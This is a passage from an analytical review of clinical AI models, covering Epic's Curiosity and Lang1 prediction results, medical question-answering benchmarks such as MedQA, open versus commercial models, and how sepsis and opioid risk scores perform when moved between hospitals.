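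Curiosity was better on 54 tasks, equal on two and worse on 22. But 30 of the wins are in the first two rows, where the alternatives were weak. On the other 48 tasks, it had 24 wins, two ties and 22 losses. For the contents of a visit, the alternative simply listed events from the patient's past, so it could never name a new disease. For telling similar diseases apart, the alternatives had been trained to pick out people with a disease such as liver cancer from patients of every kind. They were then tested on picking out liver cancer among patients with nine diseases of the liver, pancreas and bile ducts, and most scored close to 0.5, no better than guessing. Waxler and colleagues reasonably defend the wider training as closer to real use, but an alternative trained to separate those nine diseases would have been a harder test.

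Curiosity's even record against specialised models is impressive for one general model, because it had no labelled examples, while each specialised model learned from up to 5 million for its task. A hospital that wants 48 predictions might well prefer one model to 48, even if it is slightly less accurate on half of them.

Curiosity's clearest losses were in hyperlipidaemia, or high levels of fat in the blood. The models predicted heart attack, stroke, chronic heart failure and disease of the arteries over the one and three years after a drug order for the condition. Curiosity lost all eight comparisons, with an AUROC of 0.809 for a heart attack within a year, against 0.855 for the best rival.

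Waxler and colleagues don't know why Curiosity did worse than its rivals. The coarse tokens for cholesterol results are unlikely to be the cause, because the rivals used the same tokens. Sampling error may partly explain the result for heart attacks, which only 3.7% of these patients had within a year. It is a weaker explanation for heart failure, which 20% had, and Curiosity also scored lower there, at 0.925 against 0.938.

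Sampling error better explains the losses on first diagnoses. Only 0.3% of patients received a first diagnosis of alcohol use disorder within two years. For a patient at that average risk, there is an 84% chance that none of 60 sampled futures contains the diagnosis. Many patients therefore tie at zero, and the model cannot rank them.

Curiosity had the highest precision-recall score on all six of these tasks. Precision is the share of flagged patients who get the disease, and recall is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags. The score is roughly the average precision across thresholds for flagging a patient, so it depends mostly on the patients the model ranks as highest risk. For heart attacks, Curiosity scored 0.092 and the best rival scored 0.063. Even Curiosity's score means that, on average, about nine in ten flags would be false alarms.

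The developers also trained all the comparison models themselves. Most of these models received only a count of each token in the patient's history, without the order or dates. One kept the order and had the same architecture as the middle-sized Curiosity model, but the developers trained it only for some tasks and for a limited number of steps. They acknowledge that measuring how much pretraining adds would take a deeper analysis.

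All the test patients also came from Cosmos, from the same health systems and years as the training data. The results therefore don't measure performance at hospitals outside Cosmos or on patients from later years.

The rivals were clearly better at one set of predictions outside the 78, the values of test results such as total cholesterol. Curiosity's average error was 43 units, and the best rival's was 31. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (Mankowski, Ramsis and colleagues, 2026) describes Epic's successor to Curiosity, which has 4.3 billion parameters, takes in twice as much history and covers children. The new model's errors on laboratory values are 18% to 46% lower than those of Epic's previous largest model.

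### A simulated future is not yet a risk

Curiosity's 60% is a frequency among futures the model generated. Bedi, Fries and Shah (2026), in *How to interpret ‘zero-shot’ results from generative EHR models*, warn against treating such frequencies as a real patient's chances. Stanford HAI's summary of their commentary puts these models at about the stage language models had reached between OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020). They are promising but still need refinement and calibration before clinical use.

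The models that the commentary calls simulators may differ less from tools built to predict than it suggests. An ordinary risk score also comes from patterns in past records, and if 60% of the patients with a simulated risk of 60% do return, the simulation is as good a forecast as any. The main objection is that developers have seldom shown that their simulated risks match outcomes in this way. Waxler and colleagues did check calibration for the number of visits in a year, and found average gaps between predicted and actual frequencies of 0.4 to 5.1 percentage points. For disease risks, they mainly reported how well the model ranks patients, which does not test calibration.

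The Stanford researchers recommend that developers report calibration and how often simulated timelines run to completion. They also recommend reporting results separately for rare and common events, and testing models on very different populations without retraining. Finally, they recommend auditing models for administrative shortcuts, such as basing a forecast on a discharge code instead of the patient's illness.

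Epic's researchers seem to accept most of this. Mankowski and colleagues write that the new model still needs several checks, including local calibration, timeline completion, and results by patient group and event frequency. Nigam Shah, one of the three Stanford critics, is a co-author of their paper.

### What fine-tuning added to Lang1

Jiang and colleagues trained Lang1 on web text and 180 million clinical notes, which cover 11.7 million patients and were written between 2003 and 2023. The notes make up a ninth of the collection's tokens, but the team drew equally on both sources during training. They built versions with 100 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The 1-billion version took 30 days to train on 64 Nvidia H100 chips. Renting the chips for that long would cost about $180,000, which a large university hospital could afford.

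For testing, the team built ReMedE, a benchmark of 668,331 notes from NYU Langone. It has five tasks:

- From a discharge note, predict whether the patient will return within 30 days.
- From an admission note, predict whether the patient will die in hospital.
- From an admission note, predict the length of stay, in four bands.
- From an admission note, estimate a standard score for the burden of chronic illness.
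- From an admission note, predict whether the insurer will at first refuse the claim.

The main results come from notes written in 2024, after the pretraining data ends. This is a harder test than Curiosity's random split because medical practice, coding and patients change over time.

Without fine-tuning, every model, including GPT-4o and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1, did poorly on four of the five tasks, with AUROCs from 0.366 to 0.717. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.942 on the fifth task, predicting in-hospital death.

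As Lang1 was pretrained on years of hospital notes, it got steadily better at answering questions about a passage, but its predictions on ReMedE, including which patients would be readmitted, stayed close to chance or below it.

After fine-tuning on up to 362,259 discharge notes, each labelled with whether the patient returned, the 1-billion-parameter version predicted readmission with an AUROC of 0.765. It beat the best model without fine-tuning on all five tasks, by margins ranging from 0.017 for death to 0.237 for refused claims.

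Jiang and colleagues also fine-tuned a randomly initialised model on the same discharge notes, and it scored 0.070 lower than the pretrained Lang1. Lang1's score for predicting readmission was about 0.27 above chance, so about 0.20 of that gain came from the labelled examples and about 0.07 from pretraining. The hospital's records were essential, mostly because they showed whether each patient was readmitted.

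Even the 0.070 is not all due to records, since half of Lang1's pretraining was on web text. A comparison with Meta's Llama 3.2, which has about as many parameters and was trained on some 9 trillion tokens of public data, gives a better idea of what the clinical text added. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and a 70-billion-parameter model on the same tasks, and Lang1 beat both by 0.036 to 0.068. Its lead over Llama was widest when there were few labelled examples. The models differ in other ways, so this comparison is only a rough measure.

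Some features of the test probably worked against the large general models. The team had the resources to adjust only a small part of the 70-billion-parameter model. Every fine-tuned model also received at most the first 512 tokens of a note, although the average discharge note runs to about 1,000 words, so models that could use long documents gained no advantage. The team couldn't access GPT-4o's probabilities, so it estimated them from ten answers per question. Every risk estimate was therefore a multiple of 10%, the same weakness as in estimates drawn from ten sampled futures.

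The difference between Lang1 and Curiosity probably comes from what the next token represents. In a timeline, the token after a discharge may be the patient's return, so pretraining on timelines already includes the outcome, whereas the next token in a note is usually just more of the sentence. Jiang and colleagues similarly suggest that predicting the next word of unlabelled notes does not capture the link between a note and what happens later.

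### Local outcomes without a language model

A hospital can also learn from its own outcomes without a language model. *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* (Brown, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with gradient-boosted trees, a standard method that combines many small decision rules. One task was to predict which patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center would go home within 24 hours. The other was to predict which emergency patients would move to intensive care within a day, using MIMIC-IV, a newer database from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-III.

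| Model | AUROC, discharge | AUROC, intensive care | Brier score, discharge | Brier score, intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.537 | 0.517 | 0.384 | 0.060 |
| GPT-4 | 0.629 | 0.602 | 0.251 | 0.219 |
| Locally trained trees | 0.847 | 0.894 | 0.134 | 0.042 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Giving every patient a probability of 50% scores 0.25, and GPT-4's predictions of discharge did no better on this measure. GPT-3.5's score of 0.060 on intensive care probably means little, because a model can score well on a rare outcome by giving nearly everyone a risk close to zero. Its AUROC of 0.517 shows that it could barely distinguish patients who received intensive care from those who did not.

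Brown and colleagues then added five similar patients, with their outcomes, to each prompt. GPT-4 improved by only about 0.01 on each task.

The discharge task suited the tree models unusually well. Its main inputs were 15 measures taken from logs of staff activity in the charts, which the researchers picked because an earlier tree model relied on them most. A general language model has no information about how such logs relate to discharge at Vanderbilt. Both GPT models are also several generations old, and the researchers noted that GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of what current models can do. It is better evidence for the value of training on local outcomes, since the tree models were trained on those outcomes and not on any medical text.

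Later work mostly fits this explanation. *ReMedi* (2026) tests a fine-tuned model for clinical prediction. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned step by step about readmission in that study, it caught 99.2% of the patients who returned, but only because it predicted a return for nearly everyone, including about 97% of the patients who did not return. Fine-tuned models did better.

A general model can still help make predictions from patient records. *LLM Embeddings Match EHR Foundation Models*, an article on HealthManagement.org, describes a study that rewrote coded records as plain text and used a general model to turn the text into lists of numbers. A second model, trained separately, made predictions from those numbers. On some tasks, this approach matched or slightly beat a model pretrained on records, although it needed far more computing. A hospital with outcome data for its own patients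 may therefore get much of the benefit without pretraining a model on any records.

### Where records help, and the errors they pass on

Hospital records seem to help most when the outcome depends on how hospitals and insurers behave. Lang1's gain over general models was smallest on death in hospital and largest on refused insurance claims. This is probably because medical textbooks describe the signs that a patient is gravely ill, which admission notes often list, but don't explain how insurers treat claims from NYU Langone. Similarly, Curiosity roughly halved the average error in predicting how many times a patient would be admitted in a year, from 0.187 to 0.088, and it also did better on length of stay and readmission.

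A model that learns how institutions behave will also learn their poor practices. Several of the comparisons Curiosity won involved predicting the progression of kidney disease. These tasks count a patient as progressing from stage 2 to stage 3 when the code for stage 3 appears in his chart. If some clinics enter that code promptly, perhaps because it affects what they are paid, and others wait for years, the model will learn the difference and predict faster decline at the prompt clinics. The test can't detect this error because it scores predictions against the same codes.

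Hospital records also reflect what doctors already suspect. The model Curiosity flagged many patients with pancreatic cancer before their diagnosis, but doctors may already have been ordering scans and blood tests in the weeks before it. Waxler and colleagues say their analysis cannot separate a real early warning from an investigation already under way. If the model is mostly picking up such investigations, it would help least with the patients whom nobody has thought to investigate.

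Errors from unequal care are the hardest of these to find. For example, two groups of 1,000 people might each have 100 cases of kidney disease. If doctors test everyone in the first group but only half of the second, the records will show 100 cases in the first and 50 in the second. A model that fits the records perfectly will give the second group half the risk of the first. A hospital that uses the scores to choose whom to test will test the second group even less. AUROC and calibration can look excellent within each group because the 50 missed patients are counted as healthy.

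Checking a model's accuracy by demographic group is still worthwhile. Jiang and colleagues found that Lang1's readmission scores were least accurate for patients aged 85 to 90 and more accurate for women than for men. Waxler and colleagues published AUROCs by demographic group for five tasks. These checks can show differences in how well a model predicts what is in the record, but they cannot identify patients whose illness was never recorded.

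General models may avoid some local bias because they weren't trained on the local data. In the Vanderbilt study, GPT-4 was fairer than the trees in all 12 comparisons by race, age and sex, which measured how evenly flags and errors were distributed across groups. But GPT-4 predicted poorly for everyone, so a hospital would gain little from that kind of fairness.

The same problems would affect using these models to choose treatments. Epic's researchers hope that Curiosity will eventually answer questions such as what would happen if a patient started metformin, a diabetes drug, today. *TWICE* describes the usual approach, which is to write the treatment into the record and simulate what happens next. The answer is reliable only if the record contains everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the patient's outcome. If doctors tend to withhold a drug from frail patients and the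 tokens don't capture frailty, the drug will appear to work better than it does.

A larger model won't by itself correct the errors in hospital records. Training lowers the loss by bringing the model's predictions closer to the records, including their missed diagnoses and billing habits. To find a missed case, researchers need information from outside routine care, such as a study that gives every participant the same blood test.

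## Answering medical questions: academic open models and commercial ones

The first drug to try for high blood pressure is much the same at every hospital, and a model can learn it from published journals and guidelines without patient records. University teams can therefore compete in answering questions like this if they have an open-weight general model, public medical text and enough computing power to train the model on that text.

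### The Meditron recipe

Meditron is a good example because its developers published their code and most details of the training. *MEDITRON-70B* (Hernández Cano, Romanou and colleagues, 2023) describes further training of Meta's Llama 2, in versions with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, on 48.1 billion tokens of text. About 87% of the tokens came from full research papers, 12% from abstracts, and only about one in 440 from clinical guidelines, the texts closest to what a doctor would look up. Another 1% was general text, included because a model trained only on new material tends to lose earlier abilities.

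The team then continued Llama 2's pretraining on this collection with 128 Nvidia A100 chips. At the reported 40,200 tokens a second, one pass through the collection takes about 13 days for the larger version, or 41,000 chip-hours. NYU Langone used slightly more chip-hours, on newer chips, to pretrain from scratch a Lang1 model with one-seventieth as many parameters.

The model was then fine-tuned on practice questions for each exam, including 10,178 for MedQA. For the best results, it also reasoned through each test question five times, and the most common answer was used. The table gives accuracy on MedQA with and without the medical pretraining.

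| Method | Llama 2 (70B) | Meditron (70B) |
|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58.4% | 59.8% |
| Fine-tuned on exam questions | 61.3% | 65.4% |
| Fine-tuned, reasoning step by step | 63.9% | 67.8% |
| Fine-tuned, most common of five answers | 63.8% | 70.2% |

Meditron's headline score of 70.2% is 11.8 points above Llama 2's score in the first row. But Llama 2 also gained 5.4 points from exam practice and voting, so the medical text accounts for the other 6.4. The medical text helped less elsewhere, and Meditron's average lead across five benchmarks was 2.8 points. The developers advised against using Meditron in medical applications without further testing, including randomised trials.

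### What a MedQA score shows

The MedQA test has 1,273 questions. A typical question describes a patient in a paragraph and asks for the diagnosis or the next step in treatment, with four possible answers (or five in another version). Guessing scores 25% with four options, the usual pass mark is 60%, and researchers cite 87% as the score for human experts. Scoring well requires extensive knowledge of diseases and drugs and the ability to apply it to the details of a case.

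Some of the questions are faulty. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points to wrong answer keys and to questions about images that the dataset doesn't include. A model can therefore lose marks for a correct answer, and small differences between high scores mean little.

Models also score much higher when they are given a list of possible answers. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave 12 models 2,576 questions from MedQA and two similar sets, first with the options and then without them. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. The wording of the questions may explain part of the fall, since one that asks "which of the following" can have several reasonable answers when the options are removed. The lower figure is still probably the better guide to practice, because patients' problems don't come with a list of possible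 answers.

Models may also have seen the questions before, because MedQA is widely available online. To test this, Nananukul and Kejriwal showed each model only the answer options and asked it to reconstruct the question. The best model reconstructed 26.8% of the questions, although it could have inferred some from distinctive options. Models scored 7.4 points higher on the questions they could reconstruct, and the gap was 14.5 points when they had to answer without options. But every model got most of its correct answers on questions it could not reconstruct, so memory probably inflates the scores without explaining most of them.

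### Whether medical training beats the untouched model

Google set the commercial standard with Med-PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters, and then with Med-PaLM 2, which scored 86.5% on MedQA in 2023. Meditron beat Med-PaLM with about an eighth as many parameters but remained well behind Med-PaLM 2. OpenAI's GPT-4, a general model, scored 86.1% in the same year, which raised the question of what medical training was adding.

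Comparing Meditron with GPT-4 can't answer that, because the two models differ in almost every way. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) instead compared seven medical language models, including both sizes of Meditron, with the general models they were built from.

The layout of a prompt can change a model's score considerably, and the best layout for one model is seldom the best for another. A developer who tunes the prompt for a new medical model and reuses it for the older general one therefore gives the medical model an advantage. To avoid this, Jeong and colleagues tried up to 110 combinations of layout and worked examples for each model separately and kept whichever did best on practice questions. They counted a win only when the difference was too large to put down to chance.

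With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical models won 12.1% of the comparisons, tied 49.8% and lost 38.2%. Without examples, they won 9.4%. That share rose to 70.5% when the researchers tuned the prompt only for the medical model and counted any lead as a win. Part of the increase came from former ties, because a lead of a single question now counted as a win, and the rest came from the one-sided prompt tuning. Most early claims for medical models came from comparisons with one or both of these weaknesses.

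Jeong and colleagues suggest that the general models had already learned much of the material used to adapt the medical ones. Most of the medical models were adapted mainly on papers from PubMed, the main index of medical research, and the open collections for training general models often include those papers too.

These results seem to contradict Meditron's own, but the difference may come partly from how researchers collect the answers. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the study, tested the larger Meditron without worked examples. The model won none of 13 tests when it could write freely, but won four and lost three when restricted to the option letters. Meditron's developers had also taken the single most probable token as its answer in their simplest test.

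The extended study added questions about real clinical notes. With three worked examples, the medical models won 26.7% of these comparisons against their base models and lost 56.7%. One of them, Clinical-Camel-70B, won 87.5% of its comparisons without examples but none with them. Its training had included conversations, while its base model had not been trained to follow instructions, so it had perhaps learned more about responding to requests than about medicine. When both models in each pair were fine-tuned on the test tasks, the medical ones led by an average of 1.6 points on medical knowledge but had no consistent lead on notes.

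Newer medical models have done better against their base models. Ren and colleagues tested 13 of them, all with fewer than 10 billion parameters, on eight mostly exam-style benchmarks, and 12 improved on their base models. For many of these models, developers had gone beyond medical papers and used worked reasoning as training data or rewarded correct answers. But Qwen3-8B, a general model from the Chinese company Alibaba without added medical training, had the highest average score at 66.0%, compared with 61.3% for the best medical model.

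The gains also carried over unevenly to patient records. Ren and colleagues built a second test from 1,000 hospital admissions in MIMIC-IV, in which models choose a missing drug or the right procedures from eight options. Google's medical model MedGemma-4B scored 17% higher than its base model on the exam-style questions but 27% lower on the hospital test. On the same test, HuatuoGPT-o1's medical training improved one of Meta's Llama models by 31% but a stronger Qwen model by only 1.5%. The Qwen version still scored higher, so the choice of base model mattered more than the medical training.

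### Open and closed models compared

In March 2025, a team led from Harvard Medical School published a study in *JAMA Health Forum* comparing two general-purpose models, GPT-4 and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, on 92 difficult diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Seventy cases came from an earlier study of GPT-4, and the team added 22 that were published after Llama's training ended.

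Gaige's *Open-Source AI Matches Top Proprietary LLM in Solving Tough Medical Cases* reports that Llama's suggestions included the correct diagnosis in 70% of cases, against 64% for GPT-4. Llama put the correct diagnosis first in 41% of cases and GPT-4 in 37%. In a set this small, a six-point lead is only four to six cases, so the result is better read as a tie. Llama also got 73% of the 22 new cases right, which makes it unlikely that it was just reproducing published answers.

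GPT-4 was two years old by then, so the study could not show that open models had caught up with the best commercial ones. Nananukul and Kejriwal's comparison, which they ran in September 2026, is more current. It covers 14 models, including these:

| Model | Type | MedQA | MedMCQA (Indian entrance exams) | MedBullets (harder US cases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Closed, general | 94.7% | 83.8% | 89.1% |
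| Qwen 3.7 Plus | Closed, general | 94.7% | 83.8% | 87.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open-weight, general | 94.4% | 82.4% | 87.5% |
| MedGemma 27B | Open-weight, medical | 92.0% | 79.7% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | Open-weight, general | 91.9% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| MedGemma 4B | Open-weight, medical | 85.6% | 73.0% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Open-weight, general | 67.5% | 58.4% | 57.4% |

The top three models are too close to separate on any of these exams, but the closed model GPT-5.6 Luna scores highest when the answer options are removed. The paper's figures for cost per correct answer imply accuracy of about 66% for GPT-5.6 Luna across the three exams and 60% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The comparison did not include Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, so the gap between open models and the best closed ones could be wider.

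The two MedGemma models lost the most accuracy when the answer options were removed, 40.0 and 37.6 points. Medical training may make models rely more on the options, as Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest, but they didn't test the general models that MedGemma was built on, which might have lost just as much. On MedBullets alone, the smaller MedGemma's loss was about average.

Scale and general training seem to matter more than medical specialisation for questions that published knowledge can answer. Qwen 3.5 9B has a small fraction of Med-PaLM's parameters and no special medical training, yet it scores more than five points higher than Med-PaLM 2 did in 2023. Nananukul and Kejriwal compared pairs of models from the same developer and found that the larger model scored an average of 8.7 points higher.

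Private records probably matter even less for such questions. The evidence is indirect, because none of these studies added hospital records to a model and measured the change. But models can already beat the experts' score on MedQA, and the facts it tests are in textbooks. Hospital records are likely to matter more for predicting refused insurance claims, where Lang1 had its largest gain, because textbooks don't contain the information needed.

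### Narrow specialties and models on site

Medical training should help more in a narrow specialty, because general models have been trained on less text about it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, tested 30 models on the records of 405 patients with nasopharyngeal cancer, which starts behind the nose. Each model received only the information doctors had at the point in care being tested. A separate model graded the answers against a checklist written for each patient, and its grades matched those of clinical experts on about 80% of the items the experts checked.

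General models still made the best decisions. GPT-5.1 scored 85.6 out of 100 for decision quality, and the open-weight Qwen3.6-27B ranked third at both hospitals that supplied patients. A medical model, HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, came last with 29.8, though its small size must partly explain this. Another medical model, Baichuan-M2-32B, was the best at finding and using the relevant evidence in a record, but made weaker decisions than the leaders.

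All 30 models did badly at staging, which means working out how far a cancer has spread, and the highest score was 56.0. Typical mistakes included counting harmless lymph nodes as cancerous and misapplying the rules that combine the findings into a stage. These mistakes matter because the stage helps determine how intensively doctors treat the patient. A model fine-tuned on this cancer's staging rules, with cases checked by specialists, might do much better, but Zhang and colleagues did not train one.

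Academic models also have an opportunity in languages other than English. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) trained eight small Qwen models further on German medical text and used GPT-5-mini to choose between pairs of answers. The score of a 7-billion-parameter model against a general model twice its size, which had no extra training, rose from 0.26 to 0.46, close to parity. The smaller model could suit a hospital that can't afford hardware for the larger one.

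The German models also began to sound medical before their medical knowledge improved. GPT-5-mini's preferences reached 90% of their eventual gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, but accuracy on exam questions took 3.5 billion to reach the same point. With so few models, the difference could be chance, and no doctors checked the answers. Still, this result is a good reason not to judge a medical model by how professional it sounds.

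A hospital may accept a somewhat weaker model to keep patients' records on its own computers. The hardware it needs depends on the model. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B needs 810 gigabytes of memory, or at least 11 of the chips that trained Meditron, while Qwen3.6-27B needs 54 gigabytes and fits on one. Small models also differ widely in accuracy, with Qwen 3.5 9B scoring 24 points higher on MedQA than Llama 3.1 8B.

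Nananukul and Kejriwal argue that a model run on site is often the only kind a clinical team can use, because identifiable records generally cannot leave a hospital's control. That seems too strong, since US hospitals already connect ChatGPT to their records under contracts that HIPAA allows. Running a model on site does give a hospital more control, including over fine-tuning on local data and when to change versions. But the hospital must then do the set-up and maintenance that a commercial supplier would otherwise handle, and Gaige notes that closed models have so far been easier to connect to record systems.

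## What happens when a model moves to another hospital

A hospital controls a model it runs on its own computers, but the model has usually learned from patients somewhere else. Distribution shift is the difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. Two hospitals can differ in what their records contain, in how common an outcome is, or in how often patients with identical records have that outcome.

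### Why the same chart can carry a different risk

Suppose the man with pneumonia goes to a hospital that supplied none of the training data. Patients there may be older and have more diseases. The nurses may record that he lives alone by ticking a box, so a model that reads only notes won't receive that information. The billing staff may enter a general code for pneumonia, where staff at other hospitals would use one that names the bacterium.

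Hospitals also differ in when they order tests. One might measure lactate, a sign that tissues are short of oxygen, in everyone with a fever, while another might measure it only in patients who look very ill. Having a lactate result at all is then a warning sign at the second hospital but provides almost no information at the first. Treatment policies change the outcome itself. If a hospital sends a nurse to every discharged patient who lives alone, fewer of those patients will return than a model trained elsewhere predicts.

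All of these also change over time within one hospital. Jiang and colleagues found that Lang1 and an earlier model from the same hospital both made worse predictions the later the test notes were written.

Some shifts make the predicted risks wrong without changing how patients are ranked. If nurse visits halve everyone's risk, patients stay in the same order and the AUROC barely changes, but every prediction is twice as high as it should be.

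AUROC can also fall simply because the patients are more alike. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested an Epic model at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham. The model warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its AUROC for sepsis within the next eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Most people in an emergency department are clearly not developing sepsis, so they are easy to rank below those who are, but nearly everyone in intensive care has abnormal readings, which makes the ranking harder. An AUROC from one hospital is therefore a poor guide to another unless the two treat a similar mix of patients.

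### Epic's opioid risk score in three health systems

Epic's opioid risk score is a conventional predictor, not a language model, but it is a good example of a vendor's product that outsiders tested on a large scale. In *External validation of Epic's Risk of Opioid Abuse and Overdose Model* (2026), Hooker, Rossom and colleagues studied primary-care patients aged 18 to 75 with no diagnosis of opioid use disorder in three US health systems. They counted how many received that diagnosis or had an overdose over the next 12 months.

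| | Had an event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 185 | 2,480 | 2,665 |
| Not flagged | 2,177 | 699,926 | 702,103 |
| Total | 2,362 | 702,406 | 704,768 |

The score flagged only 7.8% of the patients who had an event, and only 6.9% of its flags were right. Yet its AUROC was 0.815, which Hooker and colleagues call excellent.

These figures are compatible because AUROC measures performance across all possible thresholds, while a clinic uses one. The threshold here was so high that only one patient in 264 crossed it. The AUROC of a yes-or-no flag is the average of its sensitivity and specificity, which for this flag is about 0.54. Most of the score's ability to rank patients therefore lies below the threshold, where nobody acts on it.

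Few flags were correct, mainly because the outcome was rare. Only 0.34% of patients had an event, so even a flagged patient, who was about 20 times as likely as the average patient to have one, probably wouldn't.

A lower threshold would catch more events but raise many more false alarms. If the scores of patients with and without events form two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.815 implies that the threshold used should catch 7.7% of events, which is almost exactly the share it caught. Under the same assumption, a threshold low enough to catch 60% of events would also flag about 109,000 people who have none, and only about one flag in 78 would be correct.

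The low sensitivity is therefore weak evidence that the score transferred badly. Any model with this AUROC and threshold would have about the same sensitivity, even in the hospitals where Epic developed it. Calibration is a better test of whether the move hurt the model's performance, and Hooker and colleagues judged it poor. They report that the model underestimated risk for patients who had events, but any realistic model of such a rare outcome would do that. To judge calibration, a clinic would need to compare predicted and actual rates.

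A flag that is right 7% of the time may be enough to prompt a doctor to ask a few questions, but it would not justify stopping a patient's pain medication.

### Epic's two sepsis models

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model was a form of logistic regression, which adds up weighted risk factors, and used the same weights at every hospital. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. In 2021 Andrew Wong and others at the University of Michigan tested it on their own patients. The AUROC was 0.63, according to a summary of the results by Dutta and colleagues. At the threshold tested, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct.

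Part of the gap came from a disagreement over how to define sepsis. One of the Michigan researchers said in Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. The first model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the alert could just reflect that suspicion. Dutta and colleagues cite a later study in which the model's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when researchers counted only predictions made before treatment began.

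Results also varied between hospitals. In *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, Malcom describes a study of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies covering 922,754 patients or stays. The average AUROC was 0.65, and chance explained almost none of the variation between results.

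Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, and its developers trained it on a clinical definition of sepsis based on suspected infection with organ damage. Each health system can retrain it on local records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it in four health systems, all of which had retrained it on their own records.

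| Health system | AUROC | Score threshold that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

The new version of Epic's sepsis model beat the old one, whose AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, at all four sites. But a score of 30 does not mean the same risk in Michigan as it does at Emory. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Epic recommended a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation. That threshold would have caught fewer than 60% of cases in Michigan and more than 60% at the other three sites.

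The figures in the last column result from test schedules. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so a hospital with a slow laboratory gets less protection from the same software. Following this advice, Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count, who made up nearly a third of all the Michigan cases.

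Because all four sites had retrained the model, this study cannot show how much of the improvement came from Epic's redesign and how much from local data. The alerts were also live, so they may have led doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that define a case of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues avoided that problem by hiding the scores from staff. After training on about 250,000 local encounters, the model reached an AUROC of 0.89, but its calibration was still relatively poor. Its scores, scaled from 0 to 1, differed from the observed rate of sepsis by an average of five percentage points, even though only 2.9% of patients had sepsis.

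In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic responded that the pooled studies mostly covered its first-generation models, and pointed to the four-system validation of the new one. That is a fair reply about the product Epic now recommends, but it is less helpful to the more than 100 organisations that, by Epic's count, were still using the first version in August 2025.

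A university's model can also perform well at another hospital. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested a sepsis model from Duke University's health system in the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community provider (*Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*). The AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960 across four sites. Emergency departments are the easiest setting for a sepsis model, so these figures don't show that it is better than Epic's.

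### Language and record models in new places

There is less evidence on language models. In *Generalization in Healthcare AI*, Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2024) studied ClinicLLM, which predicts readmission from admission notes, at four hospitals in one New York health system. All four supplied training data, so none was new to the model. The researchers first fine-tuned one shared version on notes from all four, then a separate version for each. They tested both kinds on patients who first appeared in the second half of 2021, after the training period.

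| Hospital | Its fine-tuning notes | AUROC, shared | AUROC, local | Calibration error, shared | Calibration error, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102,275 | 0.746 | 0.740 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 51,545 | 0.730 | 0.732 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 4,502 | 0.699 | 0.716 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 3,451 | 0.512 | 0.572 | 0.42 | 0.22 |

A calibration error of 0.42 means that predictions at Hospital 4 were off by an average of 42 percentage points. The score of 0.512 means that the ranking there was no better than guessing. Much of the drop seems to be due to the passage of time, because the shared model scored 0.709 on other Hospital 4 notes from the training period. Hospital 4 probably supplied only a few hundred of the later notes, so 0.512 is a rough figure.

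Sample size didn't fully explain the difference in performance between hospitals. When Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned the model on equal numbers of notes from the two largest hospitals, it still did better at Hospital 1. It also did much worse on patients over 60 than on young adults, with AUROCs of 0.648 and 0.808, so a hospital with older patients should expect a lower score.

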